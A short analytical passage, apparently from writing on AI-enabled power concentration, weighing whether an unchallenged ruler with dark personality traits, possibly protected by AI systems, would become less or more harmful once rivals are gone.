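A ruler with no rivals left might behave better than he did while rising to power. Davidson points out that people with dark traits often harm others because it helps them get something, and that a ruler with great wealth and no challengers has less to gain from it. For example, a Machiavellian who spread lies about his competitors might stop when he no longer had any competitors.

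This is less reassuring if the ruler is sadistic or vengeful, because he would want to hurt people even when he gained nothing by it. It is also hard to test, since few rulers have ever felt completely safe, and Stalin may have feared even the rivals he had already defeated. A ruler protected by AI systems would have less to fear, but he would also have less reason to hide any cruelty he enjoyed. We don't know which effect would matter more, and we could learn little about it from how he behaved while he still needed allies.
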